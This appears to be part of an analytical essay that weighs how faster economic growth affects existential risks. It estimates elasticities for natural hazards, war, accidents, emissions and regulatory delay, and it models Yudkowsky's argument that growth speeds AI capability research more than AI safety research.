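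The extinction limits help settle the 2014 exchange between Christiano and a commenter over an outside risk of 0.01% a year. That rate, 1 in 10,000, is above even the most cautious limit. Over a thousand years it adds up to almost 10%, compared with about 1.1% at a yearly rate of 1 in 87,000 and about 0.1% at 1 in 870,000. The commenter himself thought the true rate was below 0.01%, but he expected progress to continue for many thousands of years. He also worried about contact with aliens, which Christiano thought could be ignored because a first visit would have to fall within one particular stretch of ten thousand years out of hundreds of millions.

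They also disagreed about what to do if the risk was real. The commenter favoured general progress because people had sped it up before, whereas he knew of no clear success in steering it. Christiano answered that anyone who believed in a 0.01% risk should prepare for those specific catastrophes. He argued that cutting the yearly danger by 1% would be worth about as much as speeding up all progress by 1% for a year, and would probably cost far less, because the world already spends so much on progress and so little on surviving a volcanic winter. That reply seems right to methodical planners of almost any outlook, since it compares two ways of buying the same reduction in risk.

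Natural hazards also matter less to the case for growth than they first appeared to. At an outside risk of 0.002% a year, the benefit of faster growth equals Christiano's guess at the expected harm through AI. Natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year (about 0.0011%) is lower than that, so the benefit from natural risk alone is probably smaller than even that very small harm.

Growth changes how many people natural disasters kill. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Haiti in January 2010 and killed more than 100,000 people. Six weeks later, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile, releasing about 500 times as much energy, and killed around 500. Haiti's earthquake was shallow and close to the capital, but Chile also had money, engineers and building codes that it enforced. The hazard at each level of development already includes this wealth effect, and growth doesn't change how often earthquakes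 happen, so their frequency has an elasticity of 0.

### Ageing and disease

An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Growth has paid for medicine that saves huge numbers of children and middle-aged people, but it has barely changed this doubling time. People therefore age at about the same rate per calendar year however fast the economy grows.

With 40-year careers, about 2.5% of experienced people retire each year. In the time output takes to double, a profession therefore replaces 87.5% of its members at 2% growth and 70% at 2.5% growth. The lower turnover helps fields retain hard-won practical knowledge but also keeps more defenders of mistaken orthodoxies in place, so whether it helps overall depends on the profession.

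Medicine might one day slow ageing itself. The treatment would depend on the level of development, so both worlds would get it at the same stage and e would still be 0. A trial that has to follow patients for twenty years is an exception, because extra money can't make the patients age faster.

Growth affects infectious disease in more ways. Since 1918, influenza and coronaviruses have caused five pandemics that probably began in animals, about one every twenty years. Many virologists suspect that a sixth, the influenza of 1977, came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. None of the six came close to causing human extinction.

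Humanity's long survival can't settle how dangerous natural diseases are now, because our ancestors lived without air travel. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a disease that would once have killed off one region could now spread much further. They calculate that for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and by more than 870 if the strictest limit on the old risk is right. Anyone who believes the risk is that high therefore needs evidence that modern conditions have raised it that much.

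Air travel makes outbreaks spread further, but the number of flights per year depends on how rich the world is, so this danger has an elasticity, e, near 0. Clearing a forest brings people into contact with new animal viruses, and e is 1 for this danger if the world clears the same forest on either path. For research on dangerous pathogens, e is also near 1 if the number of experiments depends on how far biology has advanced. If laboratories instead repeat the same risky work every year, each year adds to the danger and e falls towards 0.

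Christiano was right that growth doesn't affect ageing or most everyday infections. The same isn't true of diseases that people might create, which are also the most likely to be catastrophic.

### Civil war

Armed conflict has increased over the past few years. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most in any year since its records began in 1946 (Uppsala University, *UCDP*, 2026). Thirteen were wars, meaning that battles killed at least 1,000 people during the year. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, gives a figure of more than 255,000 from the same programme's data, so the total is uncertain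 by at least a few per cent. Either figure is about three deaths per 100,000 people.

World output grew by about 3% in each of those years. Conflicts between states quadrupled in two years while growth barely changed, so other causes can easily outweigh any effect growth has. There were far fewer independent states in 1946, so the record is less alarming than it sounds.

Poor and stagnant countries have more civil wars, but that doesn't show that slow growth causes war, because war also damages economies and bad government can cause both. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall in 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999 to find changes in growth that fighting could not have caused. In the median African country, farmers irrigate only 1% of cropland, so a dry year is bad for the economy.

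They first measured how much changes in rainfall altered growth, and then used only the rain-driven part of growth to predict civil conflict. They counted any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in the year. A fall of five percentage points in growth raised the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points, an increase of nearly half over the average chance of 27%. Future rainfall did not predict present growth, which would have been a sign of a problem with the method. The effect of growth on conflict did not differ significantly between richer and poorer countries, or between more and less democratic ones.

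A bad harvest leaves young men without work and easier for militias to recruit. Poor governments also have weak armies and bad roads, so they struggle to put down rebellions. Miguel and colleagues thought both explanations were probably right. But rainfall was a fairly weak predictor of growth. Its F-statistic, a standard measure of predictive strength, was 4.5, and researchers usually want at least 10. Ordinary comparisons of growth and conflict in the same data showed no significant link.

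In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Ciccone (2011) challenged the finding because the original study measured the change in rainfall from one year to the next. Rainfall usually returns to normal after a very wet year, which counts as a sharp drop on this measure even though there was no drought. When Ciccone used the amount of rain in each year instead, he found that conflict tended to come two years after high rainfall, which is not what one would expect if drought caused war. With data up to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict.

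Two of the original researchers, Miguel and Satyanath, defended their result in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011). They repeated the full two-step analysis with amounts of rain and got a similar effect of growth, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). They also argued that changes in rainfall are a reasonable measure because people respond strongly to losing what they had the year before. But they found that rainfall no longer predicted African growth after 1999, so the later data can't show whether growth affects conflict, only whether rain does. They thought revisions to the underlying data mattered more than the dispute over rainfall measures, because the old and new conflict data had a correlation of only 0.85.

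Prices on world markets provide another test, since a farmer in Colombia can't affect the price of coffee. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, gathered 46 natural experiments of this kind and put 37 of them on a common scale. On average, price changes had no effect on conflict, but higher prices for farm products reduced fighting and higher prices for oil increased it. Growing crops takes many workers, so a higher price gives potential fighters a better alternative to fighting. Oil employs few people and makes the territory more valuable to whoever controls it. The result for crops is weaker under a method that allows the true effect to vary from study to study (p = 0.165), and some of the crops that didn't fit the pattern were grown on mechanised farms or large plantations.

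Ciccone, who criticised the first test of this idea, has since found support for it. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) examined 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. A large rise (one standard deviation) in the prices of a country's farm exports cut the chance that a civil war would begin by about 30%. The finding depends on weighting each product by a fixed share of the country's exports. The effect is no longer statistically significant if the shares change over time, but the price index then also picks up changes in how much the country sells, which political trouble may cause.

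The rainfall estimate implies a rough elasticity, e, of about −0.2. At 2% growth, making growth 1% faster adds 0.02 percentage points, which by the 2004 estimate lowers the chance of conflict by about 0.05 points, or about 0.2% of the average. Statistical uncertainty alone allows anything from nearly 0 to −0.35. The estimate also may not apply to steady growth, because a drought is a sudden disappointment, while people who have known 2.5% growth all their lives may be no more content than people who have known 2%. Given these uncertainties and the oil results, a range from −0.4 to 0.2 is reasonable for civil war.

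### War between states

Civil wars kill more people than wars between states, but a war that permanently ruined civilisation would probably involve several major powers. The evidence on wars between states is less favourable to growth. Boehmer (2010), in *Economic Growth and Violent International Conflict*, studied states from 1875 to 1999 and found that economic growth raised the risk of violent conflict with other states, while growth in military spending did not. He argues that several good years in a row make leaders more willing to answer a challenge and to escalate. Boehmer and Sacko (2023), in *Economic Growth’s Catalyzing Effect on War*, attribute this to optimism among leaders and the public, and argue that trade and democratic neighbours counteract it.

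Joseph Schumpeter championed a much older view, that industrial societies gradually lose interest in war. Both views could be true. Boehmer and Sobek (2005), in *Violent Adolescence*, argue that very poor and very rich states are the least prone to conflict with other states, and those in between the most. If so, a country that grows faster spends fewer years at the middle income levels where conflict is most likely. That would favour faster growth even if it made each of those years somewhat more dangerous.

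Changes in relative power matter too. If China's economy is going to overtake America's at some level of development, a war over which country comes first would be a transition risk, with an elasticity of 1. Wars that arise from old territorial claims or a ruler's temperament have an elasticity closer to 0. Boehmer's finding suggests that the overall elasticity is above 0, but it concerns a single country's growth, which also makes that country stronger relative to its neighbours, so we can't infer from it what would happen if every country grew faster. Any elasticity from 0 to 1 seems reasonable.

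The yearly chance that war causes an existential catastrophe is even harder to estimate. The survival method that works for natural hazards is almost useless here because nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. Over that period, the one-in-ten test rules out only rates above about 1 in 35 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead use the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, for which President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit for all natural causes together.

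The one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year. Even so, the worked example's invented hazard of 0.10 for war, spread over 50 years, is 1 in 500 a year, six times the illustrative 1962 risk of 1 in 3,000. If every year carried that 1962 risk, the hazard over 50 years would be about 0.017, and the gain from less war in a 25% faster economy would fall from 0.0125 to about 0.002. Permanent collapse may be much more likely than extinction after a nuclear war, which would raise these estimates again. How much growth helps by reducing war therefore depends at least as much on the guessed hazard as on the elasticity.

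### Accidents

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. The United States had about 24 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the early 1920s and a little over one a century later. Flying has also become much safer. Rich societies make familiar machines safer, and once a technology is mature, its safety improves faster than travel grows.

The elasticity e depends on whether drivers in the fast world crash more often than drivers in the slow world did when they had the same cars, and there is no obvious reason why they should. We can't estimate e directly from the fall in deaths per mile, because that fall came with better cars, roads and hospitals, which both worlds have at the same level of development.

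The 0.8 in the worked example is probably too high for ordinary industrial accidents, because most of them happen during everyday operation, which faster growth doesn't speed up at a given level of development.

Unlike ordinary accidents, nuclear false alarms might threaten civilisation. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed what looked like a full Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into them. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles. Such errors are a state risk for as long as countries keep missiles ready to launch, so their elasticity is near 0.

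Accidents with new technology are different because people have to try each new thing for the first time. If the risk per trial is the same on both paths, e is 1. It rises above 1 if the next trial begins before engineers have understood the last failure. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two broke up in the air early in 1954. Investigators needed months to trace the cause to metal fatigue. If airlines had bought Comets more quickly, more would have been flying with the same flaw when the first one failed.

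No one can measure the yearly rate of accidents that would ruin the whole future, because none have happened. An elasticity range of 0 to 1.2 covers these cases. If the hazard is 0.05, as in the worked example, a 25% faster economy would face a hazard of 0.04 at the bottom of that range and 0.052 at the top.

### Resources and emissions

An economy decouples from resources when its resource use grows more slowly than its output. Decoupling is relative if resource use still rises and absolute if it falls. The world has achieved relative decoupling. It extracts about three and a half times as much raw material as in 1970 and produces nearly five times as much, so each 1% of extra output has come with about 0.8% more material. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have lately grown by about 1% a year while output has grown by about 3%. Some rich countries have achieved absolute decoupling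 from emissions. Britain's emissions within its own borders have roughly halved since 1990, although its economy is much larger.

These ratios describe how resource use changes as the world gets richer. We can use them to estimate how much the world will use up on the way to some level of development, which affects the size of the hazard. They aren't estimates of e, because they don't show whether faster growth would raise or lower that total.

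If the amount of fuel people burn each year for heating, driving and running machines depends on how developed the economy is (an elasticity of 0), an economy growing at 2.5% burns a fifth less before output doubles than one growing at 2%, whatever the rate of decoupling. After 35 years, however, the faster economy has produced about 10% more in total, and at the same technology it would have burned more fuel. Faster growth therefore looks bad for the climate if we compare the two economies in 2060, but good if we compare them at the same level of development.

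The second comparison is the right one if clean technology arrives when the economy reaches a certain level. It often does. Solar panels, for example, became cheap through research and mass production, both of which growth speeds up. But if emissions stop only when governments agree to stop them, and that takes a fixed number of years, the faster economy does more damage before they stop, and the elasticity could be 1 or more.

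Materials that go into lasting things behave differently from fuel. By weight, about half of what the world extracts is sand, gravel and similar minerals, mostly for construction. Like the steel in the earlier example, much of this goes into buildings and roads that an economy needs to reach a given level, so the total is the same on both paths and e is 1. If half of material use has an elasticity of 1 and the rest 0, the average is about 0.5, or a little lower because some construction only replaces what has worn out. Christiano was therefore right that most resource use speeds up by less than the economy.

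Running out of a resource is also unlikely to be an existential catastrophe in itself. It matters more because it can cause wars and could make recovery from a collapse harder, since survivors would no longer find coal and metal ores near the surface.

### Ranges for the elasticities

The rates in this table measure different things, because only some of these processes have a meaningful yearly chance of existential catastrophe.

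| Process | Yearly rate | Range for e | What the range rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | Extinction: probably below 1 in 87,000 | 0 | Data on the rate; physics for e |
| Ageing | About 2.5% of experienced people retire, with 40-year careers | 0 | Data on ageing; arithmetic for careers |
| Natural disease | About one pandemic every 20 years | 0 to 0.3 | Judgement |
| Disease from research | Unknown | 0.5 to 1.2 | Judgement |
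| Civil war | 57 of the 65 conflicts in 2025 were within states | −0.4 to 0.2 | Data, though disputed (Miguel and colleagues; Blair and colleagues; Ciccone) |
| War between states | 8 conflicts in 2025; chance of existential catastrophe unknown | 0 to 1 | Data for the sign (Boehmer); judgement for the size |
| Accidents | 1.2 million road deaths; chance of existential catastrophe unknown | 0 to 1.2 | Judgement |
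| Resource use | Emissions growing by about 1% | 0 to 0.6, but 1 or more where recovery or clean-up takes calendar time | Data on use; judgement for e |

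## Safeguards that take calendar time

Slow processes favour growth when they are harmful, as wars and disasters are, but they count against it when they protect people. If lawmakers need ten years to regulate a dangerous technology, however fast the economy is growing, then faster growth means that the technology has advanced further by the time they finish. Over ten years, output multiplies by:

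1.018^10 ≈ 1.20 at 1.8% a year, or 1.04^10 ≈ 1.48 at 4%

The law therefore arrives after output has grown by 20% in the first case and 48% in the second. Suppose the technology becomes dangerous once output is 30% above its starting level. The slower economy reaches that level in nearly 15 years, almost five years after the law arrives. The faster one reaches it in less than seven years, more than three years before the law arrives.

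*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point by comparing faster technology to a slowdown in everything that doesn't speed up with it. A century of inventions arriving in ten years is like the same inventions arriving on their usual dates in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The formula for hazards also works for safeguards. If people would ordinarily build up an amount of protection P by some level of development, an economy growing s times as fast has P × s^(e−1) when it reaches that level, where e is now the growth elasticity of the safeguard. With s = 1.25, a safeguard that doesn't speed up (e = 0) is at 80% of its usual strength, and one with an elasticity of 0.5 is at 89%.

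We can use this to calculate how slow a safeguard has to be before growth does harm. In the earlier worked example, a 25% faster economy stopped being safer once the hazard from new technology rose by about 15%. If that hazard is inversely proportional to protection, it rises by 15% when the safeguard's elasticity is about 0.38. But the example assumed a large hazard from war (0.10). With the smaller hazard based on the Cuban Missile Crisis (0.017), the threshold elasticity is about 0.8, so safeguards would have to keep up with most of the speed-up for growth to be harmless.

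### Laws and treaties

Governments have often taken a long time to control a new danger. The last two columns show how much an economy would grow during each delay.

| Rule | Start of the count | Rule takes effect | Delay | Growth at 1.8% | Growth at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bombing of Hiroshima, August 1945 | March 1970 | 24.6 years | 55% | 162% |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | First scientific warning, June 1974 | January 1989 | 14.5 years | 30% | 77% |
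| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 at the earliest | 6.6 years | 12% | 30% |

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, five countries had nuclear weapons rather than one, and the world had about 38,000 warheads. The treaty was still worth having. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and only nine have it now. A late safeguard can still prevent much of the harm if the worst hasn't already happened.

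*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the history of nuclear weapons runs ten times as fast. The bombing of Hiroshima comes three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. A treaty that still took 25 years would come after 250 years' worth of development. But we can learn little from this scenario about ordinary changes in growth, because a president facing a crisis has as many days to think at 2.5% economic growth as at 2%.

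The delay over the ozone layer is more useful because we can split it into parts. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. So almost 11 of the 13 years between the warning and the signing passed before anyone reported the hole. Faster growth would have shortened that stage, because the economy would have done research sooner and released enough of the gases to make a hole sooner.

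Only the last 28 months look like a delay that growth couldn't shorten. If an economy growing 25% faster had cut the first stage by a fifth and left the second unchanged, it would have developed about seven months further by the time of the treaty than the actual economy had. If the whole delay had been fixed, it would have developed more than three years further. This split is rough, because governments had begun talks before 1985, but it suggests that counting the years between a danger and its treaty exaggerates how much protection is lost to faster growth. But the ozone layer itself is slow to recover because the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, and economic growth doesn't make them break down faster.

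The EU AI Act has been slow mainly for procedural reasons. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The act came into force in August 2024 and gave companies two years to meet its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, 2026).

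The postponement happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready and partly because the Commission wanted to cut the burden of regulation and make European companies more competitive. In the 2013 discussion, one commenter predicted that a slowdown would make democracies more willing to take technological risks to restore growth. Europe's economy has grown slowly for years, so the postponement fits his prediction better than it fits the idea that slow growth gives lawmakers time to catch up.

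Election dates, parliamentary sessions and transition periods don't speed up with the economy. But legislators can move quickly when they agree that something is urgent. In 2008 the United States Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. So most of the delay is often the time people take to become convinced of the danger. That time depends partly on research and visible harm, which both come sooner when the economy grows faster. An elasticity between 0.2 and 0.8 seems reasonable for laws and treaties, though this range is based on judgement.

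Slowing the whole economy would be an inefficient way to give lawmakers more time. If the economy moved 10% more slowly, a technology that was ten years away would be about eleven years away. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. If that worked, it would give AI safeguards far more time than a recession could, and the rest of the economy could keep growing.

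### Public understanding

Laws depend on enough people understanding the danger, and faster growth might leave too little time for that. Wei Dai, a commenter under Yudkowsky's post, illustrated this with a simple calculation. He supposed that unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and friendly AI 2,000, and that people currently do ten units a year on unfriendly AI and one on friendly AI. Unfriendly AI would then be 100 years away with no growth, but about 35 years away if both kinds of work grew by 5% a year.

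In both cases, friendly AI is one-twentieth finished when unfriendly AI arrives. Growth doesn't change the balance between the two, but it leaves less time for something else to change it, such as a new law or a shift in public opinion. If such a change has a 1% chance each year, the chance that it happens in time is 63% over 100 years and 30% over 35. Growth would have to nearly triple the yearly chance to make up for the lost years. Dai thought it might raise the yearly chance somewhat, but not by enough.

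Yudkowsky added that the change would probably come from the movement of people already worried about AI, and that this movement was growing faster than the economy. Fast-growing safeguards lose the most growth when the wait is shorter. Yudkowsky said he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035. A movement that grew by 10% a year would be almost seven times as large at the later date. The loss is smaller if the movement grows faster in a faster economy, which owencb's guess of an elasticity between 0 and 1 allows for.

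Opinion polls suggest that people respond more to what technology does than to the passage of time. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. If concern always follows a visible advance like this, its elasticity is close to 1, because the faster world reaches the same advance sooner and people there become worried at the same level of development. Even once they are worried, however, people may take years to work out which precautions are sensible.

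Habits can take much longer to change. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General warned of the dangers of smoking in 1964. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and that share did not halve until the mid-2000s. Growth paid for some of the research and advertising campaigns, but it could hardly have made a generation of addicted smokers quit twice as fast.

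### Education and generations

Christiano claims that growth gives people more education per lifetime. This is true if we compare the faster-growing and slower-growing worlds at the same date, but that is because the faster-growing world is richer by then. At the same level of development, both worlds have the same schools and teaching methods, so a child in either gets much the same education.

The adults are different in two ways, which have opposite effects. In the faster world they have seen more development in the same number of working years, so they may have learnt more on the job. But their society was less developed when they went to school. When a 50-year-old left school at 20, output was 55% of its present level if the economy has since grown at 2% a year, and 48% if it has grown at 2.5%. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for what people learn during their careers than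 for what they learn at school.

South Korea has grown faster than almost any other country, and its generations differ greatly in education. About 70% of Koreans aged 25 to 34 have a university degree or similar qualification, compared with roughly 30% of those aged 55 to 64. The two age groups are much closer in the United States, where growth has been slower and steadier. Koreans in the older group run many of the country's companies and public bodies, so South Korea's decision-makers are less educated than its present wealth would suggest. They have managed well in many respects, which is some evidence that the gap isn't crippling.

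Some safeguards may need a new generation to take charge. People who grew up with a technology often understand it better than those who first encountered it in middle age, and a typical member of the US House of Representatives is in their late fifties. Generations are about 25 years apart, and in that time output grows by 64% at 2% a year and by 167% at 4%. How long children take to grow up doesn't depend on the economy, so the elasticity here is 0.

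How much this matters depends on whether adults change their minds. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tracks how the same Americans answered 183 survey questions over several years. On most questions, people who changed their answer tended to drift back to their old view. One exception is support for same-sex marriage in the United States, which rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s, faster than younger generations replacing older ones could explain on its own.

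Scientists also hold on to old ideas, and their influence can keep rivals out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, people who had never worked with them published about 8% more in those fields, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The lower turnover that comes with faster growth may therefore slow the correction of mistakes.

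### Does growth make people behave better?

Faster growth could still help if it makes people more cooperative, and therefore better at building safeguards. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman argues that rising living standards usually make a society more tolerant, fairer and more committed to democracy. He believes stagnation has the opposite effect, even in rich countries, because he thinks people's attitudes depend on whether they feel they are getting ahead, and only partly on how much they have. His thesis is therefore about the pace of growth, which is the kind of claim both Christiano's critics and his defenders need.

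Friedman's main evidence is the history of the United States. Median family income barely rose in real terms between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Young men starting work in the 1970s earned two-thirds more than their fathers' generation did at the same stage, but by the early 1990s new workers earned a quarter less than their parents' generation had. Friedman links this to growing hostility to immigrants, the retreat from affirmative action and the rise of armed anti-government militias. Incomes recovered in the later 1990s, and he notes that immigration and affirmative action played a much smaller part in the presidential campaigns of 2000 and 2004 than in those of 1992 and 1996.

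The United States was rich throughout, so its wealth can't explain the change. But this is one country over a few decades, and Friedman accepts that the trends had many causes. Later events also count against the theory. He expected China's growth to bring more political freedom. Chinese incomes have more than tripled since he wrote, but in 2018 the government abolished the limit on presidential terms. He also noted that the number of free countries had risen from fewer than 50 in the 1970s to nearly 90 by the end of the century. That number has hardly changed since, although world output per person has grown by more than a third.

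His definition of growth gives him a partial defence, because it requires living standards to rise for a clear majority of citizens. On that definition, much of GDP growth would not make anyone more tolerant. This also makes his thesis less useful as an argument for faster growth in general.

Studies that compare many elections support part of his account. *Economic Growth and the Rise of Political Extremism* (Brückner and Grüner, 2010) used data from 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002 and found that when growth fell by one percentage point, far-right and nationalist parties gained about one percentage point of the vote. Communist parties did not reliably gain. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examined 171 elections in 28 countries and found that right-wing parties opposed to the political system did better after economic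 contractions. Growth over several years mattered, as well as growth at the time of the election. The effect was largest where democracy was new.

These findings are about growth rates, so they are better evidence of a pace effect than most. Taken at face value, the European estimate implies that raising growth from 2% to 2.5% would cut the far-right vote by about half a percentage point. But the estimate comes from changes around each country's usual growth rate. People might get used to steady growth of 2.5% and be just as angry as before when it dipped.

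Funke, Schularick and Trebesch give another reason for caution in *Going to Extremes* (2016). They studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that the far-right vote share rose by about 30% after financial crises (from 10% to 13%, for example). They didn't find this pattern after ordinary recessions, or after severe downturns without a financial crisis. If slow growth itself were the cause, those downturns should have had a similar effect. Voters may instead have been reacting to bank rescues, debt or a sense that the people in charge had cheated them.

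Unemployment seems to damage trust in politics more than trust in other people. Algan, Guriev, Papaioannou and colleagues, in *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (2017), compared regions across Europe before and after the 2008 crisis. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the vote for populist parties. To test whether unemployment was the cause, they used the fact that regions with large construction industries before the crisis lost more jobs, and the link held. People in badly hit regions lost trust in parliaments and politicians, but their trust in one another hardly changed. Their attitudes to immigrants hardly changed either, although Friedman's theory predicts more hostility. The loss of political trust could still weaken safeguards, since people who distrust their government are less likely to accept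 its rules. But the study measured the effects of sudden mass unemployment, which isn't the same as slower growth.

The evidence on democracy is weaker still. Rich countries are more likely to be democratic, but *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu et al., 2008) found that countries didn't become more democratic as they got richer, after accounting for lasting differences between countries. That is evidence against even a wealth effect. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) found that African countries became more democratic after droughts. A temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance of a transition to democracy by 1.3 percentage points, perhaps because people give up less income by protesting when there is little work. Like the European voting studies, this result is about the short-run effect of bad years, but it points in the opposite direction.

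Yudkowsky objected to this line of argument more directly. Even if growth makes nations friendlier, he said, that helps with AI only if they then adopt the right policies, and many rich, friendly nations weren't adopting the ones he thought necessary. He was right that prosperity isn't enough. But growth could still make good policies somewhat more likely, and in 2013 few governments had given the question any thought. His observation also covers only what rich countries do, so it doesn't show whether they would act differently if they had become rich more slowly.

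### Why the pace effect is so hard to measure

Friedman's kind of argument would have helped Christiano's side, but Christiano did not rely on it. In 2014 he called the attempt to separate the effects of wealth and pace "empirically treacherous". He thought the effects of wealth were more plausible on their face, and argued that establishing an effect of pace would require a careful account of how history would have gone at a different speed.

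Fast growth soon makes a country rich, so the effects of growing fast and of being rich usually appear together. To separate them, we would need societies that reached the same level of development at different speeds and were otherwise alike. Speeds have varied widely. Britain took 58 years to double its output per person from 1780, while South Korea took 11 years from 1966. Both became stable democracies, which might suggest that pace doesn't matter much.

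But South Korea could import machines, medicines and safety standards that other countries had spent a century developing, and it could study how older democracies wrote their constitutions and regulated their factories. It also had an American military guarantee. A country that is catching up can therefore acquire safeguards much faster than the countries that invented them. If the whole world developed faster, the leading countries would have no one to copy safeguards from.

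## Does growth favour AI capability work? The argument about serial research

Yudkowsky's main argument against faster growth was that extra researchers and money would speed up AI safety research less than they would speed up the research that makes AI more powerful. If so, a richer world would reach dangerous AI with less safety work done, even if it spent the same share of its wealth on safety.

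### Yudkowsky's argument

Some research is serial, meaning that each step depends on the one before it. Other research is parallel, meaning that many people can do different parts of it at once, as when a thousand engineers each test a different setting of the same program.

Yudkowsky described safety work as "mathier and more insight-based" than capability work. He thought people would most likely fail because they ran out of time to complete one long chain of theory about how an AI could keep rewriting itself without changing its goals. They might also fail to give it the right goals in the first place. He thought capability researchers could more easily build a system from many separate pieces, and he expected them to gain more from computing power.

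Wei Dai thought that giving an AI the right goals was the harder problem. He considered it more philosophical, and he thought the world had much less untapped philosophical talent than technical talent. On his view, extra money might still do little for safety, but the reason would be a shortage of suitable people to hire.

Nate Soares, who later led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the serial argument with numbers. Suppose that making AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that many people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because the four long problems can't be solved in time, even if the same change gets all 900 years of the shareable work done.

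Yudkowsky accepted that a richer world would give more to charity, including to AI safety. But it would also put more into AI research in general, which he thought mostly pushed towards unfriendly AI. He gave the same answer to people who hoped that growth would produce more geniuses, or bring forward technology for making people smarter. Some of the geniuses would work on safety, but others would work on capabilities, where he thought extra people were more useful. He warned that people can produce any number of spurious arguments for growth by counting one good effect and forgetting that growth also hastens unfriendly AI.

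### The argument as a model

Let a field's progress per year be proportional to N^θ, where N is its number of workers and θ is its parallelisation exponent. If θ is 1, doubling the workers doubles progress. If θ is 0.5, doubling them raises progress by 41%, and if θ is 0, extra workers make no difference.

Dangerous AI arrives when capability work reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose that growth gives both fields s times as many workers (in this model, s measures the size of the workforce and not the speed of the economy). Then:

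time until dangerous AI = old time × s^(−θ_capability)

safety progress per year = old rate × s^(θ_safety)

safety progress when dangerous AI arrives = old amount × s^(θ_safety − θ_capability)

If s is 2, the safety exponent is 0.5 and the capability exponent is 0.8, AI arrives in 2^(−0.8), or 57%, of the time it would otherwise take. Safety researchers work 41% faster in that time, so when AI arrives they have made 2^(−0.3), or 81%, of the progress they would otherwise have made.

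This result depends only on the difference between the exponents. The table shows the safety progress made by the time AI arrives, as a percentage of what the original workforce would have made.

| θ_safety − θ_capability | 1% more workers | Twice as many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 99.7% | 81% | 50% |
| −0.1 | 99.9% | 93% | 79% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| +0.1 | 100.1% | 107% | 126% |

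With equal exponents, growth brings everything forward and changes nothing else, as in Wei Dai's calculation.

Yudkowsky asked about steady growth at 1% or 4%, which we can model by growing both workforces at those rates. Suppose dangerous AI would take 50 years with today's workforce, and keep the exponents at 0.5 and 0.8. Dangerous AI then arrives in about 42 years at 1% growth and about 30 years at 4%. By the time it arrives, the faster-growing world has done about an eighth less safety work than the slower-growing one. That would be a serious loss if safety researchers would otherwise have only just finished in time, but it is smaller than one might expect from quadrupling the growth rate.

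In this model, if the capability workforce doubles, the safety workforce must grow by a factor of 2^(0.8/0.5), or about three, for safety research to get as far as before. So despite Yudkowsky's objection, growth could still help if people gave a rising share of their money to safety as they got richer, but the share would have to rise quickly.

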